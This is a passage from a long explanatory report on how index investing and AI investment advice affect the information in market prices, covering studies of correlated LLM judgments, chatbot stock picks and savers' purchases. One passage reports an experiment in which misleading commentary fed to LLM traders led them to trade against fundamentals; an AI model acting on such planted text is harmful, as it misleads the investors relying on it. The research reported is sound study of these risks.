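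The 19% figure leaves out a lot of passive money. A pension fund might run its own copy of the S&P 500 in-house, and a manager who charges for picking shares might hold almost the same ones as the index, a practice known as closet indexing. *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is* (Chinco and Sammon, 2024) includes both by measuring trading when a company joins an index, since everyone who tracks that index has to buy the company's shares at about the same time. Loualiche (2023), in a discussion of the paper, explains that the value of the shares trackers must buy equals the money tracking the index multiplied by the company's weight in it. If the company's weight is 0.1% and trackers buy $1 billion of its shares, $1 trillion is tracking the index. Huebner (2024), in *The Rise of Passive Investing*, shows that trading in the cool-box maker Yeti spiked on 25 June 2021,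 the day it moved from one index to another.

By this method, passive investors held 33.5% of the US market in 2021, when index funds held 16%. The estimate is too high if speculators account for some of the extra trading on those days. If the ratio between the two shares has stayed the same, passive investors would now hold close to 40%, though that is only an extrapolation.

### Why prices can't reflect everything

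In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that market prices can't fully reflect information that costs money to gather, such as research on a chipmaker that might cost a fund $1 million a year.

1. If the share price already reflects everything that research could reveal, the fund spends its $1 million and discovers that the price is right. An investor who did no research can buy the same shares at the same price, and is $1 million better off.
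2. Every fund therefore stops doing research, and new facts about the chipmaker no longer reach the price.
3. The price is now so unreliable that one fund could earn far more than $1 million by starting its research again. Others follow, and as each one trades on what it finds, it leaves less profit for the next.
4. Funds stop joining in when the expected gain from research has fallen to about $1 million. The price is still somewhat wrong at that point, and it has to be, because its errors are what pay for the research.

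Investors who do research make their money from people who trade for other reasons, such as a family selling shares to buy a house. Those people's trades also hide the researchers' trades. Otherwise, everyone else could work out what the researchers had learned by watching the price, and nobody would pay to do the research.

By the same reasoning, the damage from indexing should be self-limiting. If ten of the forty funds that research the chipmaker become index funds, fewer people are correcting its share price, so pricing errors grow and research becomes more profitable. That gives the other thirty funds a reason to do more research and new researchers a reason to start.

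Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, in *On Index Investing*, a paper they revised between 2017 and 2022, work out how far this goes in a version of the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Each investor can buy an index fund, trade on public information alone, or pay for private research. The correlation ρ between the price and what research could reveal is given by

ρ² = 1 − (v/V) × (e^(2ac) − 1)

Here V is the variance of the part of the asset's value that research can reveal, v is the variance of the part nobody can know in advance, c is the cost of research, and a measures how much investors dislike risk. If v equals V and 2ac is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.88. If research costs twice as much, it falls to about 0.71. The proportion of investors who index doesn't appear in the formula. In this model, indexing reduces total research, but the remaining active investors adjust until research pays what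 it did before, which leaves the price just as informative.

### How much of the slack other investors take up

Real investors may adjust less than that. A manager who suspects a share has become mispriced may lack the analysts to check, or her clients' rules may bar her from buying it. Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, used the holdings of US institutions to estimate how strongly investors respond when others stop reacting to prices. They found that the response offsets about two thirds of the initial change.

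In a simplified example, 100 equal investors each buy 1% more of a share when its price falls by 1%. If 30 of them become passive and stop reacting to the price, while the other 70 carry on as before, the average reaction falls from 1 to 0.7. Each of the 70 would have to react 43% more strongly to restore the average to 1. Haddad and colleagues' estimates imply that they would react about 29% more strongly, which would bring the average back to only about 0.9. In the full model, a 32% fall in active investing over 20 years made investors' demand for individual shares 11% less sensitive to price. The same amount of buying should therefore move a price about 12% further than before.

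This measures how strongly investors trade against a price change, which is related to, but not the same as, how informative the price is. Haddad and colleagues find that shares with less sensitive demand tend to have less informative prices. They also warn against judging indexing by long-term trends alone, because computing power and data improved over the same years.

Another test of the theory is whether research now pays better. If anything, it seems to pay worse. Hannah Unterberg, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, studied US share funds from 1984 to 2024. LeCompte reports in *Passive Inflows Killing Active Returns?* that active funds' returns after fees, adjusted for the type of shares they held, averaged −0.72% a year up to 2009 and −1.82% after that. The decline was concentrated among the funds that differed most from the index.

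Her explanation starts with savers who move money from active funds to index funds. Suppose an active fund keeps $10 of every $100 in a small company its manager likes and $2 in a giant the manager thinks is overpriced, while the index fund keeps $1 in the small company and $7 in the giant. When a saver moves $100 from the active fund to the index fund, the active fund sells $10 of the small company and the index fund buys only $1. The active fund also sells $2 of the giant, while the index fund buys $7. The switch therefore pushes the small company's price down and the giant's price up, against the manager's view, whether or not that view was right.

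Such pressure should fade as other investors spot the bargain, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports Unterberg's estimate that half of it remains in prices three years later. Few clients will wait that long for a manager to be proved right. Klement (2026), in *Index funds make active managers worse*, notes that the study doesn't prove that the flows caused the decline. Huang (2024), in *The Rise of Passive Investing and Active Mutual Fund Skill*, argues nearly the opposite, that passive money makes it easier to beat the market and drives out unskilled managers. It is still unclear whether indexing has raised the reward for research, but Unterberg's results cast doubt on the assumption that it must have.

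### What reaches the price before an earnings announcement

*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2025) tests informativeness more directly. Like Weller's study of trading algorithms, it measures how much of a company's earnings news is already in the share price before the company announces it. Using several research designs, Sammon estimates that 30 years of growth in passive ownership reduced this amount by about a quarter of its average. That is a large change relative to the average, but only about a sixth of a standard deviation, so differences between announcements are much larger than the effect of indexing.

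Coles and colleagues found that index investing did not make prices less informative. They studied two US indexes, the Russell 1000 for the largest companies and the Russell 2000 for the next 2,000. Each year Russell ranks companies by market value, and since 2007 it has moved a company between the indexes only if its value passes the far edge of a band around the boundary. For example, two otherwise identical companies in the Russell 1000 might lose 12% and 12.1% of their value. If the edge falls between their new values, only the second company moves to the Russell 2000. It is close to chance which one moves, so later differences between them probably come from the change of index.

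A company that moves down goes from being one of the smallest in one index to one of the largest in the other, so index funds have to hold more of it. Between 2007 and 2016, index funds' ownership of companies that moved down rose by about 2% of each company's value, and active funds' ownership fell by a similar amount. People then did less research on these companies. Google searches for them fell by 3.8%, views of their official filings by 14.1% and analyst reports by 10.8%.

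Yet prices seemed as informative as before. Coles and colleagues checked whether past price movements predicted later ones, whether the shares showed known patterns of mispricing, and whether prices kept drifting after earnings announcements instead of adjusting at once. They found no detectable change in any of these. If that is right, some of the lost research was duplication, and savers who pay 0.03% a year for a Vanguard index fund avoid paying for it.

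### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things. Suppose every analyst stopped studying the chipmaker and waited for its results. Its share price could still adjust fully within seconds of each announcement and never drift afterwards. It could then pass Coles and colleagues' tests, but it would do badly on Sammon's because it would not have reflected any of the news before the announcement. Sammon's test seems more relevant to capital allocation, where research matters more than speed.

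The changes being compared also differ greatly in size. Index funds' share of the market rose by about 16 percentage points between 1993 and 2021, while a Russell switch moves it by about two. If Sammon's effect is proportional to the change in share, a switch should produce about an eighth of it, or roughly 2% of a standard deviation. Coles and colleagues calculate that their tests could reliably detect effects of a sixth to a third of a standard deviation. The standard deviations are of different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the tests could easily have missed an effect as small as Sammon's figures imply.

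A Russell switch also affects a few companies at a time, so a fund can respond by moving an analyst from one company to another. When indexing grows everywhere at once, the fund has no spare analyst to move. Haddad and colleagues' estimate has some of the same weakness because it comes partly from comparing one share with another.

Results also depend on the research design. In an October 2017 draft, which used an earlier method around the same boundary, Coles and colleagues reported that indexing added noise to share prices but didn't reduce their long-term efficiency. They later changed the method, and cite work showing that many studies of this boundary had compared dissimilar companies. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), a review of the literature, concludes that more passive investing goes with less efficient prices but is only one of many influences on them. A trade body for investment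 advisers paid for the author's access to journals, and many of its members would benefit from doubts about indexing.

On balance, indexing has probably modestly reduced the amount of news that reaches prices early. The case that it has made prices much less informative is weak, even though so many investors have stopped judging companies.

### From prices to factories

Less informative prices matter most if they lead to worse decisions about what to build. The clearest evidence comes from raw materials. Around 2004, investors began putting far more money into commodity indexes, which are fixed baskets of contracts for goods such as oil, metals and grain. Hayek's can maker is right to use less tin when a higher price reflects scarcity, but if the price rises because pension funds have bought a basket that includes tin, the can maker cuts back even though tin is no scarcer.

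Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Sovich (2019), in *The Economic Impact of Index Investing*, found signs that index investing made commodity prices less informative. After index investors moved into commodities, firms that used the indexed commodities made worse production decisions, had 6% higher costs and earned 40% lower profits. Gocek (2020), in *The Economic Impact of Index Investing (Summary)*, attributes the harm to poor price information, which led managers to misjudge how much capacity to build.

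A 6% rise in costs can cut profits by 40% when profit is a small difference between sales and costs. A firm with sales of $100 million and costs of $87 million earns $13 million. If its costs rise by 6% and its sales stay the same, it earns about $7.8 million, or 40% less. The role of index money is less certain. *The Real Impact of Passive Investing in Financial Markets* (2015), an early draft of the paper, compares how different groups of firms changed after 2004, which removes the effect of anything that hit them all equally. But demand from China was also pushing up commodity prices fast in those years, and that could have hurt some groups more than others. Economists also disagree about whether index investors moved commodity prices much.

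Indexing seems to raise the share prices of the largest companies by a greater percentage than those of smaller ones, even though a fund that buys 1% of the whole market buys 1% of every company. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues argue that this happens because other investors are less willing to correct the price of a giant. An investor who thinks a small company is overpriced can bet against it and spread her risk over many similar bets. There are only a few giants, so betting against an overpriced one exposes her to a lot of risk from that single company. Index money also makes the giant's price swing more, which increases the risk and deters her further.

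The evidence fits this account. Investment News NZ reports the paper's findings from 25 years of flows into S&P 500 funds, through the end of 2020. The largest companies outperformed the index in quarters with large inflows. Afterwards, company-specific share price movements increased twice as much for large companies as for smaller ones. The whole market can rise even if savers only move money from active funds to index funds, without saving more.

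A higher share price lets a large company raise money more cheaply. Index funds' money can also reach companies more directly. In *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, Sammon and Shim (2024) tried to identify who sells to index funds and found that, over 20 years, the largest suppliers of shares were on average the companies themselves. A company can supply shares by selling new ones or by paying its staff in them, so some savers' money pays for investment or wages at companies that no one at the fund has judged.

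Cheaper money could also make prices more informative. In the theoretical model in Buss and Sundaresan's *More Risk, More Information*, it encourages companies with many passive owners to take on riskier growth projects. Because these companies' future profits are then harder to predict, active investors have more reason to study them. This is possible, but the benefit is limited if the money went to the wrong companies.

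### Copying judgments and repeating one

An index fund takes its proportions from other people's judgments and adds none of its own. A widely used AI model does add a judgment, the same one for every user. To see how much this matters, take the 1,000 investors from the earlier calculation, with typical errors of $10 and a correlation of 0.1, and let the share price be the average of their estimates. Suppose some of them switch either to index funds or to a model that is typically off by only $6, and whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's. The price's typical error is then:

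| Investors who switch | If they switch to index funds | If they switch to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.18 | $3.18 |
| 300 | $3.18 | $2.86 |
| 600 | $3.20 | $3.82 |
| 900 | $3.30 | $5.41 |

In this calculation, indexing does little harm even when 900 people stop judging, because the other 100 still make most of their mistakes independently. The AI model makes the price more accurate when 300 people use it and less accurate when 600 do, even though its advice is the same. The calculation favors indexing because it ignores the weaker resistance to price swings that Haddad and colleagues found and assumes that the 100 who remain are as good at judging as those who left. It also assumes that they keep doing research, which they might not if they could ask an AI instead. The two kinds of delegation can also combine, because AI advisers may steer savers into index funds.

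Other investors can also see what an index fund will do, because its list is public. When a company joins the S&P 500 and its price jumps, they know the buyers have learned nothing new about it. But when thousands of people buy the chipmaker's shares because a model recommended them, it looks the same as buying that follows good research. An investor whose own research suggests the shares are overpriced has to consider that the buyers may know something she doesn't. This doubt may have kept buyers away in October 1987, and it would weaken the correction that Grossman and Stiglitz's argument depends on.

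## Do today's AI models make the same investment choices?

The calculation with 1,000 investors assumed that everyone who switched to AI used the same model. In practice, investors can choose among models from several companies. Investment choices could still vary a good deal in a market full of AI users if the models' mistakes are largely unrelated, but consulting a second model adds little independent judgment if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

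Several research groups have tested how alike the models are. Some found strong agreement and others found persistent disagreement, partly because they measured different things.

### Seven models in 64 market situations

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 invented trading situations. These varied in the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, the price's recent trend and volatility, and analysts' opinions. The team asked each model about each situation five times and averaged its answers.

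Two models that both buy an obviously cheap asset may agree only because both are right. To exclude such agreement, Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model usually responds to a gap between price and value, and subtracted that response from what it did. For example, if a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low, but buys 14 in one such situation, the extra 4 are its residual. The question is then whether two models' residuals tend to be high and low in the same situations.

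Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the more capable the two models were on average, the more closely their residuals matched. This held whether capability was measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. Neither measure involves trading. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

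A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021. Averaging any number of models could reduce this only to 0.010, because the models shared the remaining variance. The ratio of the two figures gives an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even a very large group of these models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

That may overstate the problem because, as Ross and colleagues point out, a residual can include sensible reactions to things other than the price gap, as well as errors. For instance, all seven models read the same analysts' views, and seven good human traders who took those views seriously would have related residuals too.

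Another possible explanation for the link with capability is that better models answer more consistently, even if they share no more mistakes. The models in the paper range from a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a phone to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weak model's answers may be partly random, which would lower their correlation with other models' answers. Averaging five answers reduces this randomness but may not remove it.

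The 21 pairs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Each model appears in six of them, so one odd model can distort nearly a third of the data. The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight models across its experiments, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A real difference would be easy to miss with so few pairs. It therefore seems premature for Ross and colleagues to conclude that using models from more companies doesn't address the main cause of the correlation.

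### Forecasters that miss together

Questions about future events offer a cleaner test, because the right answer eventually becomes known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how far LLMs' forecasting errors coincide and found a correlation of 0.77 between models. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. (The paper gives 1.3 for three models, which is really the limit for a large group.)

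People still did much better on the same kind of question. The study used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The human community scored 0.084 and the best LLM 0.161.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an earlier study's finding that ten forecasting models are worth about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68. The study tested "preference-tuned" models, which developers have adjusted using ratings of their answers, in a prediction market, where traders bet on whether events will happen. Because the result covers only one kind of model forecasting events, it doesn't show that ten chatbots asked to value the chipmaker would be worth 1.4 analysts.

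Forecasting errors can also be highly correlated because the events themselves are hard to predict. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, even though neither could have made a better forecast. Many real events are partly unpredictable in this way, so any two sensible forecasters will often make similar errors. To tell whether AI has reduced the variety of forecasts, we would need the same correlation for people who answered the same questions.

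Today's AI models have at least some useful differences. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined models' forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The best teams combined accurate models whose errors were less closely related, so a less similar model could be included even if it wouldn't have been chosen for accuracy alone.

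### Six readings of the same headline

Investors more often ask a chatbot what a piece of news means. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 about US companies to models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each model labelled every headline good, bad or unknown for the company's share price over the next day, week and month, and scored it from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good).

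One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. For the next day, four models rated this news good, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it bad. For the next month, those two switched to good, Mistral's switched to bad, and the other three answered "unknown". Microsoft's service runs on OpenAI's technology, yet the two gave opposite ratings for the next day.

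Cheng and colleagues call the disagreement substantial, but it was larger for the next week than for the next day or month. The standard deviation of the six scores averaged about 8 points for the next day and the next month. That is roughly the spread among three models scoring a headline 50, 50 and 65, which seems fairly close. For the next week it averaged nearly 15 points, closer to the spread of 50, 50 and 75.

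Some of the differences were systematic. In an analysis of the most disputed headlines, Anthropic's and Google's models tended to answer "unknown" when they traced the effect to how a company was run, while OpenAI's and Microsoft's leaned towards "good". When the models traced the effect to technology, Google's and Mistral's leaned towards "good" and Anthropic's towards "bad". Such differences might act a little like the conjectures of competing banks.

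Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' reasons. Two models gave more similar reasons when they had labeled a headline the same way than when they had labeled it differently. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the disagreement, because each model gave its label first and would naturally follow it with a reason that fit.

Models can disagree constantly and still have highly correlated judgments. Suppose one model scores every headline 15 points higher than another. Their scores never match, but the correlation between them is 1, and investors who follow them will become keener on the same companies on the same days. So Cheng and colleagues' findings don't contradict the high correlations in the other studies. The headline study also used models that are now old, and it gives no figure for how much six human analysts would have disagreed.

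Besides, six different models provide variety only if people use all six. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 59.7% of US chatbot users in 2025 and Microsoft's Copilot, which also used OpenAI's models, had 14.4%. On those figures, there is a 55% chance that two randomly chosen users both rely on OpenAI.

### Agreement without copying

AI might make markets calmer if it is less likely than people to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025) found some support for this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment on herding by the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing the original 32 financial professionals with LLMs.

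Each trader in the experiment knew how the market had moved so far and received a private signal, a color, about whether an asset's value was likely to be high or low. Hansen and Lee called a decision rational if the trader acted on the private signal. The LLMs did so 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, and the professionals 46% to 51% of the time. About 20% of the professionals' decisions belonged to informational cascades, compared with 0% to 9% of the LLMs' decisions. When the LLMs did cascade, they traded against the market's direction.

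The LLMs relied too much on their own signals. Other people's trades contain information, and an investor who wants to make money should sometimes give it more weight than her own signal. When Hansen and Lee added instructions on how to maximize profit, the LLMs gave the market more weight when that was profitable, though they still tended not to follow it.

These results concern only copying, because the researchers gave every trader a separate signal. In a real market, people who ask a chatbot about the chipmaker mostly give it the same accounts and news, or let it look them up. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model process the latest order figures and each rates the shares as underpriced. Each copy uses its own information without seeing what the others did, so all of them are behaving rationally by Hansen and Lee's measure. All 1,000 still buy, and if the rating is wrong, they all make the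 same mistake. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave this problem, which they call model monoculture, to other research.

One of their variations shows how a shared method can go wrong even when no model copies another. They used green to signal a high value and red to signal a low one, and the LLMs did about as well as before. When they swapped the colors, the LLMs made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each color meant. If a model makes this kind of mistake, all its copies will make it at the same time, wherever they are used.

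Hansen and Lee averaged the experiment's results across two versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 (3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet), Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Newer models may behave differently, but it isn't obvious how. A model that is better at working out what other traders know could have more reason to follow them.

### When everyone reads the same commentary

Ross and colleagues tested how shared information affects prices in a simulated market with one asset. The asset's fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the rest were copies of one LLM that received a rough estimate of the asset's value.

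For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as the share of LLM traders rose. When only LLMs traded, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, which corrected the price more slowly because it traded more cautiously. Acting alike did no harm here because the LLMs were right. But the researchers had more or less told them the answer, and the other traders acted at random, which made them easy to beat. The result shows that LLMs will act on a good valuation, but not whether they can produce one.

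The team then added eight comments to what every LLM read in every round, all stating that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. An LLM that relies on the comments will lower the estimate to between 92 and 96, treat the asset as overpriced, and sell when it should buy.

When the comments were neutral, every trade the LLMs made pushed the price towards the fundamental value. When the comments were misleading, that share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet, which is below the 50% expected by chance. When only LLMs traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

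The test was harsh because the gloomy comments instructed the LLMs to trade on the lower estimate, and no comment contradicted them. Human traders given only this advice might also have followed it, but the experiment had no human group. It also ran each condition only three times.

Ross and colleagues conclude from this result that mixing models from several companies can dilute mistakes that come from one company's training. It does not protect against a mistake in a source that every model reads, because the same false report can mislead even very different models.

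### The stocks that chatbots pick

The experiments so far told the models which asset to consider. When an investor asks an open question, the model also screens the companies.

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, have collected stock recommendations from several LLMs every day since August 2025. They record each recommendation before its outcome is known, so the models can't have seen the outcome in training. The models included two versions of ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their tasks included choosing a portfolio of stocks to beat a market index over the next year and managing an existing portfolio.

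All the models favored large technology companies whose shares had been rising. Semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the average AI portfolio, and the mix of industries differed substantially from that of the S&P 500, according to *AI managed household portfolios*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. ChatGPT 5.0 typically chose around twenty stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini usually named only four or five stocks. ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for financial advisers, quotes the paper's statement that many sectors "are not represented in the portfolios at all" and reports that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated over time.

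Media attention seems to explain much of this. The companies in the portfolios had received an average of 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for companies in general. Larger companies tend to be better known, but the researchers found that media attention was a major driver of the choices. A listed manufacturer that the press hardly mentions would therefore have little chance of being chosen, whatever its prospects, and the regional bracket maker isn't even listed.

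The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.75% over six months, but large, expensive, fast-rising shares generally did well over that period. When Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, price relative to assets, and recent performance, the lead shrank to 0.64%, which could easily be chance. The models showed no sign of skill at picking companies, but their picks didn't do badly either.

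These portfolios were similar in style but not identical, and a test in China shows that results can vary widely. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes how a team at Tsinghua University had models trade Chinese shares using data from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the market index rose 36.9%. The team had removed everything that identified the companies, so the models couldn't favor well-known ones. That may be one reason their choices diverged, but models that hold only a few stocks can also get very different results by luck.

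### What savers buy after asking

Most savers don't ask for a list of stocks to beat the market, and they get very different answers from those who do. Baldinger studied customers of a US wealth-management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Her data link each customer's questions to the assistant's answers and the customer's later purchases. After customers began using the assistant, the share of their new purchases going into index funds instead of individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points, from about a third to about two fifths.

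Baldinger estimates that the advice reduced the cost of holding too few investments by an average of 0.43 percentage points of return a year, or $43 for every $10,000 invested. For the least diversified customers, the reduction was 1.01 points.

These customers may have turned to the assistant because they had already decided to buy funds, but a business decision by the platform helps to rule this out. Gupta (2026), who supervised Baldinger's doctoral research, explains in *Your Portfolio on AI* that in December 2025 the platform rewrote the hidden instructions given to its assistant before every question, so that the assistant would name particular investments more often. The platform reversed the change in January. The share of answers that recommended buying a named stock or fund rose from 18% to 33% with the change and fell to 6% after the reversal. Funds' share of customers' purchases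 rose by 8 percentage points while the change was in force and fell by 8 points afterwards.

One company edited a paragraph of text, and its customers' purchases shifted within weeks. The customers hadn't asked for the change and probably didn't know about it. A bank that wanted to change how its loan officers judge borrowers would have to persuade or retrain them one by one.

Within ten trading days, customers acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying, although some would presumably have bought anyway. Gupta thinks the advice persuades people because it refers to what they already own. Despite these personal reasons, 54% of the recommendations were for the same fund, Vanguard's VTI.

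This concentration is much less worrying than having a fifth of everybody's money in Nvidia would be. VTI is an index fund that covers nearly the whole US market, so its buyers add no new judgment of any company. If the advice is wrong, the error is more likely to be in how much to put into shares, or into American shares.

Choukhmane and colleagues found a similar preference with a different method. They asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated people following its answers throughout their lives. Over 99% of the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. Individual companies, gold and cryptocurrencies each received only a few percent of the money. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

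The advice still varied with the person asking. The model recommended putting less into shares when requests were written by women or by people who knew less about finance, and the differences in advice between groups added up to 4% to 5% of wealth at retirement. About two thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended shareholdings came from differences in the questions they wrote. The other third arose because the model answered the same question differently depending on whether the researchers labelled it as coming from a man or a woman. These differences make the advice less uniform, but they don't bring any knowledge about companies into the market.

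Choukhmane and colleagues also noticed that the recommended mix of investments tended to drift with the market. A saver who wants to keep 60% of her money in shares would normally sell some after a boom and buy more after a crash, which slightly steadies prices. The model mostly let the proportion rise and fall. If millions of savers followed it, fewer would buy in a crash, though the simulations didn't cover effects on prices.

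### Why the question matters so much

The same kinds of model recommend Nvidia in one study and a whole-market fund in another, mainly because the questions differ. Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks that would beat an index, which a fund that tracks the index can't do. The savers in the other two studies mostly described their situation and asked what to do. Gupta reports that when customers didn't name a stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

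In both cases the model may be repeating the answer its sources most often give to that kind of question. In 2025, news about promising stocks was full of chipmakers. Textbooks and personal-finance forums recommend cheap index funds to savers, and Gupta suspects that the immediate source is Reddit's large community of Vanguard enthusiasts. In early tests by Carlin and colleagues, the exact wording and tone of a request made no difference, so the kind of question appears to matter more than the phrasing.

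If this explanation is right, how similar AI users' investments become will depend largely on what they ask for. Customers invited by a brokerage to look for opportunities will end up with portfolios closer to Carlin and colleagues', while most people invited by a pension website to plan for retirement will end up in index funds.

### The evidence from real markets

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of these effects in actual trading. They found that when the models disagreed more about a company's news, more of its shares changed hands the next day and its returns were lower over the rest of the week. A plausible reason for the lower returns is that optimists can always buy a share, while pessimists may find it hard to bet against it, so disagreement pushes the price too high at first.

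The link between the models' disagreement and lower returns may not come from AI, since news that divides the models probably divides people as well. But the link weakened by 67% during unexpected ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were trading on chatbots' advice and that this advice varied. The variety also had a drawback, since prices reacted more slowly to large companies' earnings when the models disagreed more.

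Other evidence suggests greater similarity. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports a study in which small investors' trading around earnings calls became more like that of professionals after ChatGPT's release. This is an improvement if AI helps people understand the calls, but it also means that the two groups' trading differs less than it used to.

AI's effect on investors may depend on where they discuss investments. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025) compared two websites. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes articles about companies, AI use was associated with less disagreement between users and with trades by small investors that better predicted prices. On Reddit's WallStreetBets forum, AI use tended to rise after bursts of buying and was associated with moods spreading from one user to another. Seeking Alpha users seem to have agreed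 more because they were better informed, while WallStreetBets users seem to have agreed more because they were excited about the same things.

Professor Wu, one of the economists who studied stock queries on a Chinese AI platform, thinks chatbots mostly echo the market's existing mood, according to CUHK Business School. If so, a model shared by many investors would mostly amplify the most common opinions rather than add a new one.

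The AI-driven hedge funds described earlier remain the main evidence that professional AI investors needn't make the same choices. According to NBER's summary of the study, their returns were less closely related to one another than other funds' returns were, even among funds pursuing the same broad type of strategy. But the study ends in 2024 and covers machine learning of all kinds, so it is little guide to funds that rely on the same few LLMs.

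Some small investors now copy a model's trades directly. Sikder (2026), in *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*, reports that seven AI-run portfolios from one company had attracted nearly 52,000 investors and $200 million by July 2026. Their money follows at most seven sets of choices, however many people join.

To find out whether AI has made investors' mistakes more alike, researchers would have to know which trades followed AI advice, what those investors would otherwise have done, and what the companies turned out to be worth. Gupta notes that economists at the AI companies can usually see people's conversations but not their trades, while other researchers see only the trades. Baldinger's data include both conversations and trades for one platform, but the customers she studied mainly moved into funds, so their trades are weak evidence of how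 they judged particular companies.

Even a complete list of an AI agent's trades wouldn't show why it made them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed research on LLM trading agents, some of which already trade real money in public contests, and found no study that records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. If two agents buy shares in the same chipmaker on the same morning, an outsider can't tell whether they had separate reasons or read the same article.

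Nobody has yet measured, in a live market, whether the mistakes that LLM-using investors make about companies are more correlated than those of the investors they replace. Nobody has measured whether their trades have made share prices a better or worse guide to companies' future earnings, either.

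## What do people still add when models judge companies, start-ups and borrowers?

A share price combines many investors' opinions, but a private firm usually has only a handful of possible backers, each of whom says yes or no, so a single misjudgment can end a project. People are also most likely to know something that isn't in the records when the firm is private. Economists have tested whether that knowledge still improves decisions when a model does much of the judging, and the results depend largely on how much the records already contain about the borrower.

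### Why authority encourages research

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) asks what kind of organisation makes the best use of soft information, which only the person who gathered it can verify. For example, a loan officer who has worked with a company's president for years may come to believe that he is honest and prudent, but she can't prove it in a report to her boss. A mortgage application is different because anyone can check the tax returns. Stein later wrote that his idea of soft information follows Hayek.

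Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. If he runs his own small bank, he knows he will have money to lend, so he has a reason to learn about local firms. In a large bank, somebody may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move his budget there, which wastes what he has learned. Telling head office about his borrowers doesn't help, because every officer wants more money to lend and would praise his own applicants.

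Suppose he has $2 million to lend and two applicants, each equally likely to be sound or weak. A sound firm earns the bank $100,000 on a $1 million loan and $180,000 on $2 million, while a weak one earns it $20,000 on $1 million. Without research, he lends $1 million to each. Research helps only when one firm is sound and the other weak, because he can then lend all $2 million to the sound firm and earn the bank $180,000 instead of $120,000. This happens half the time, so research is worth $30,000 on average.

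Now suppose that half the time head office changes his budget to either zero or $4 million, and neither firm can borrow more than $2 million. With zero he can't lend to either firm, and with $4 million he must lend both the maximum, so he has no choice to make. His research is now worth only $15,000 on average, so he will do less of it.

The small bank has a drawback too, since its money stays in Little Rock even when Tulsa has better borrowers. And when officers can document what they learn, they may do more research at the large bank, because good evidence wins them a bigger budget. Stein expects them to spend too much time writing reports.

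The theory fits what happened when American banks merged. The combined banks tended to cut lending to small businesses significantly, and Stein cites evidence that the lost loans had been profitable on average. But technology was already making it easier to record information about small firms. Mazet Sonilhac's *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror* describes his study of French banks as high-speed internet spread between 1999 and 2007. The banks began lending to small firms farther away, and the quality of their loans didn't suffer.

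### Lenders who could adjust the machine's answer

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested directly whether discretion helps. They studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, a form of lending. All subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. Many suppliers restricted how far their staff could depart from the recommended limit.

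At the end of November 2018, the service gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it for their expertise and private information. These suppliers departed from the model more than before but didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' defaults fell by 13% more than the other group's. (A default here could mean a payment less than a month late.)

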